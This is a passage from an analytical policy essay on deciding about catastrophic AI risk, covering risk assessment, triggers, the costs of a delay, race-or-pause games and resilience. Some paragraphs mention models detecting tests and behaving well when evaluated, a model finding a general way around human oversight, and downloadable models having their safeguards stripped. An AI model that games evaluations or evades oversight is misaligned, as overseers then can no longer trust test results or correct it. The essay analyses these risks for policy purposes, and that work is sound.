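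However, insurers in the terrorism programme mainly estimate how much they would lose if the attack happened. AI experts disagree mostly about whether the catastrophe will happen, and underwriters have no past claims to help them judge that. Carpenter and colleagues admit that the estimates can't be checked without a real catastrophe. Their mathematics shows that analysts who skip the exercise underestimate the risk, but only relative to the underwriters' own figures, and it relies on the assumption that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero. If the underwriters share a bias, the exercise will make that bias look official. The exercise is therefore more promising for finding gaps in emergency plans than for estimating probabilities.

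### Lessons from reactors and spacecraft

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) builds on methods engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. An assessor lists an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and available tools, then traces how each could lead to harm. The assessor estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A reviewer could ask for such an assessment before a large training run or a release and concentrate on its weakest step.

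Some engineering methods for estimating risk don't carry over to AI. Engineers can work out how often a power grid will fail from its layout and the failure rates of its generators and transformers. A neural network has no comparable parts, and a capable system may find a way to fail that analysts didn't include in their model. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

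Treating a model's safeguards as independent is risky, just as it was with the control rods in the *Reactor Safety Study*. A model that finds a general way around human oversight could defeat several safeguards at once.

Wisakanto and colleagues want to combine the results into absolute estimates of risk. The reactor study's history suggests relying more on comparisons, such as whether a new model is riskier than the last one or which route to harm needs attention first. It also suggests testing the reviewers. If they approve every project, outsiders can't tell whether the projects were safe or the reviewers believed whatever the developers told them. Officials could find out by occasionally submitting a model with a planted flaw.

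### Evidence that arrives in time

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing from its project with the Future of Life Institute, gives policymakers five questions for anyone who proposes an AI policy:

- Is the relevant actor a person, a person working with AI, or the AI itself?
- What evidence does the proposal rely on?
- Which kind of risk is it mainly about?
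- What evidence would change the proposer's mind?
- Will that evidence arrive before the chance to act has passed?

Officials should also put the last question to themselves before they pay for research.

If some models can detect a test, the test's value of information falls, and officials can calculate by how much. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.5%. But if half of all dangerous models detect the test and behave well, the test catches only 45% of them, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 2.8%. An official who didn't know that models could detect the test would underestimate the remaining chance of danger by a factor of more than five.

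The briefing also recommends tracking a few indicators and tying them to decision points. The indicators include how long a task AI can complete alone and how much AI research it does. The briefing doesn't specify a threshold for any indicator or what action should follow, so a government would still have to decide both.

A government using a trigger would have to allow for the time it takes to act, as the planners on the Thames do. Suppose ministers want a law in place before AI can complete a month's work, about 160 hours, without help, and passing the law takes a year. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that year, so work on the law has to start when AI can handle 20-hour tasks. If the length doubles every two months, it grows 64-fold, and work has to start at two and a half hours. If the government set its trigger at 20 hours and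 progress then sped up to the faster rate, the law would be six months late. The government could instead pass the law now and use the trigger only to bring it into force, which might cut the response time from a year to a few weeks.

### What a one-year delay would have to achieve

Consider a one-year worldwide delay to the most capable new models, which would make it less likely that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. The calculation needs four assumptions:

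- As before, such a catastrophe would kill 820 million people, each life valued at $1.6 million. The loss is about $1,300 trillion.
- The delay would cost $1 trillion in lost economic output, a little under 1% of what the world produces in a year.
- New treatments would arrive a year later, and 500,000 people would die who would otherwise have lived. At the same value per life, that is $0.8 trillion.
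- Inspection and compensation would cost $0.2 trillion.

The total cost of the delay is $2 trillion. There is no good evidence for the cost of the delayed benefits, and someone who expects AI to transform medicine within a few years would put it much higher. The table compares the delay with a $10 billion testing programme.

| Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability, one-year delay | Break-even probability, testing programme |
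|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% | 0.0015% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.008% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.08% |
| None | Never worth the cost | Never worth the cost |

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave this catastrophe a 2% chance with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The delay would be worth its cost at either figure if it removed a tenth of the risk, but at neither if it removed only a hundredth. So two ministers who agree on the probability can still disagree about the delay if they have different expectations of what researchers would achieve in the extra year. Experts have published many estimates of the chance of catastrophe but very few of how much any particular measure would reduce it.

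The testing programme passes much more easily. Even if it removed only 1% of the risk, its break-even probability would be below the 0.12% that the 2023 sceptics gave to a worse outcome.

These figures count a death in 2076 the same as a death today. If officials discounted a loss fifty years away at 2% a year, every break-even probability would be about 2.7 times as high. The delay also has to be worldwide. If only some countries delay, the delay could remove none of the risk or even increase it.

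### When only one state pauses

Suppose two equally advanced states are developing superintelligence, and each can race or pause. Winning the race safely is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If both pause, there is no catastrophe, and each eventually gets benefits worth 50. If only one races, it wins, but there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, but they take fewer precautions and the chance of catastrophe is 25%. The table shows one state's expected result for three possible levels of harm from a catastrophe.

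| This state | Its rival | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 300 | Catastrophe costs 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Races | Pauses | 70 | 40 | 25 |
| Pauses | Races | −15 | −45 | −60 |
| Races | Races | 12.5 | −37.5 | −62.5 |

If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 100, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race as one. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone must become less secure. But that formula leaves out the harm from a catastrophe, which is the main reason anyone would pause.

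At a cost of 300, each state does best by matching its rival. At 400, each should pause even if its rival races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a 15% risk from racing and finds all three situations in a more detailed model. It also finds a fourth, in which the leading state pauses and the weaker one races to overtake it. In that model, a joint pause is easier to sustain if the loser shares in the benefits, or if neither side is sure that it could build superintelligence.

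The paper argues that states increasingly see a loss of control as damaging. But much of its evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which show what researchers and voters think and may not show how a government would act. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute.

Which experts a state believes can change its incentive to pause. A state that put the risk from racing at 0.1% instead of 15% would match its rival's pause only if the loss from a catastrophe were almost 50,000, or 500 times the value of winning. Two governments that listen to different experts may therefore fail to agree even if both want to avoid a catastrophe.

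In this example, a one-sided pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 15%, but the state that pauses loses the race and still bears the remaining risk. If the rival is more careless, the total risk could rise. Gan (2026) finds such a case in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models a leading state and a follower six months behind. In that model, two kinds of safety rule make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but a catastrophe more likely overall, because they slow the leader late in the race and let the follower catch up when AI is already very capable.

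### When an agreement can hold

If a catastrophe means a loss of 300, the states mainly need to trust each other. A state should pause if it thinks there is more than a 43% chance that its rival is really pausing. A treaty alone might persuade it of that, and inspections would help.

If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, a state that is certain its rival will pause still gains by racing. The agreement therefore needs inspectors who can catch a secret programme early enough for the other state to start racing again. A cheating state that is caught in time gets 12.5 instead of 70. If inspection costs nothing, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time is above about 35%.

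Gan argues that this kind of deterrence weakens over time. Even if both sides stop developing better AI, they keep adding chips, so a state that cheats later can advance faster. In Gan's main example, the follower would initially need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. After two years of the agreement, it would need less than six. The leader therefore has less time to respond, and the burden of stricter monitoring eventually outweighs the agreement's benefits.

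| Gan's assumption | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't hold even at the start |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause by the United States and China, much longer than any of these. The exact lengths in months mean little, because Gan assumes the national payoffs and takes several other inputs from the project's scenario. The mechanism is still plausible, and it suggests that a long pause should limit the growth in chips as well as their use.

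### Resilience instead of restriction

A government could avoid many of these problems by making society harder to hurt. It could help hospitals patch their software faster, have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, keep manual controls for the power grid and rehearse AI emergencies. One state can do all this without a treaty, a shared model of the risk or an agreed probability. Most of the work would also help against ordinary hackers and natural epidemics, so it passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test of doing some good even if the risk from AI is negligible.

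Restrictions do little about a foreign laboratory or a model that people have already downloaded. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that people can remove the safeguards from downloadable models fairly easily. In its 2026 research priorities, the institute made resilience a fourth main area, alongside risk assessment, safer design and control, because growing numbers of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough.

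The main objection to relying on resilience is that it works only for disasters from which people can recover. Many people with high estimates of AI risk fear an AI system that is more capable than the engineers and works against them, and manual controls on a power grid may not help in that case. Even for misuse, some defences take years to build, while downloadable models may match today's best within months.

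The size of the worst outcomes matters too. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion and a 1% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity. The expected losses are $200 billion and about $13 trillion. Resilience that halved the damage from the smaller disaster would reduce expected losses by $100 billion. A restriction that removed a hundredth of the chance of the larger one would reduce them by about $130 billion, although the evidence for the 1% estimate is much weaker than for the 20%.

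The Federation of American Scientists recommends resilience together with better testing, limits on access to dangerous models, controls on high-risk uses and faster work on defences. It says resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". According to the Singapore document, developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. This is a good argument against treating resilience as a complete substitute for restriction, but it doesn't justify an expensive restriction that removes very little risk.

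The two approaches work best together just before a company publishes a powerful model for anyone to download. Until then, a government can still require tests and give defenders a few months to patch the weaknesses that the model finds. The government can end this delay at any time, whereas publication is permanent. But the delay helps much less if a developer in another country publishes a similar model first.
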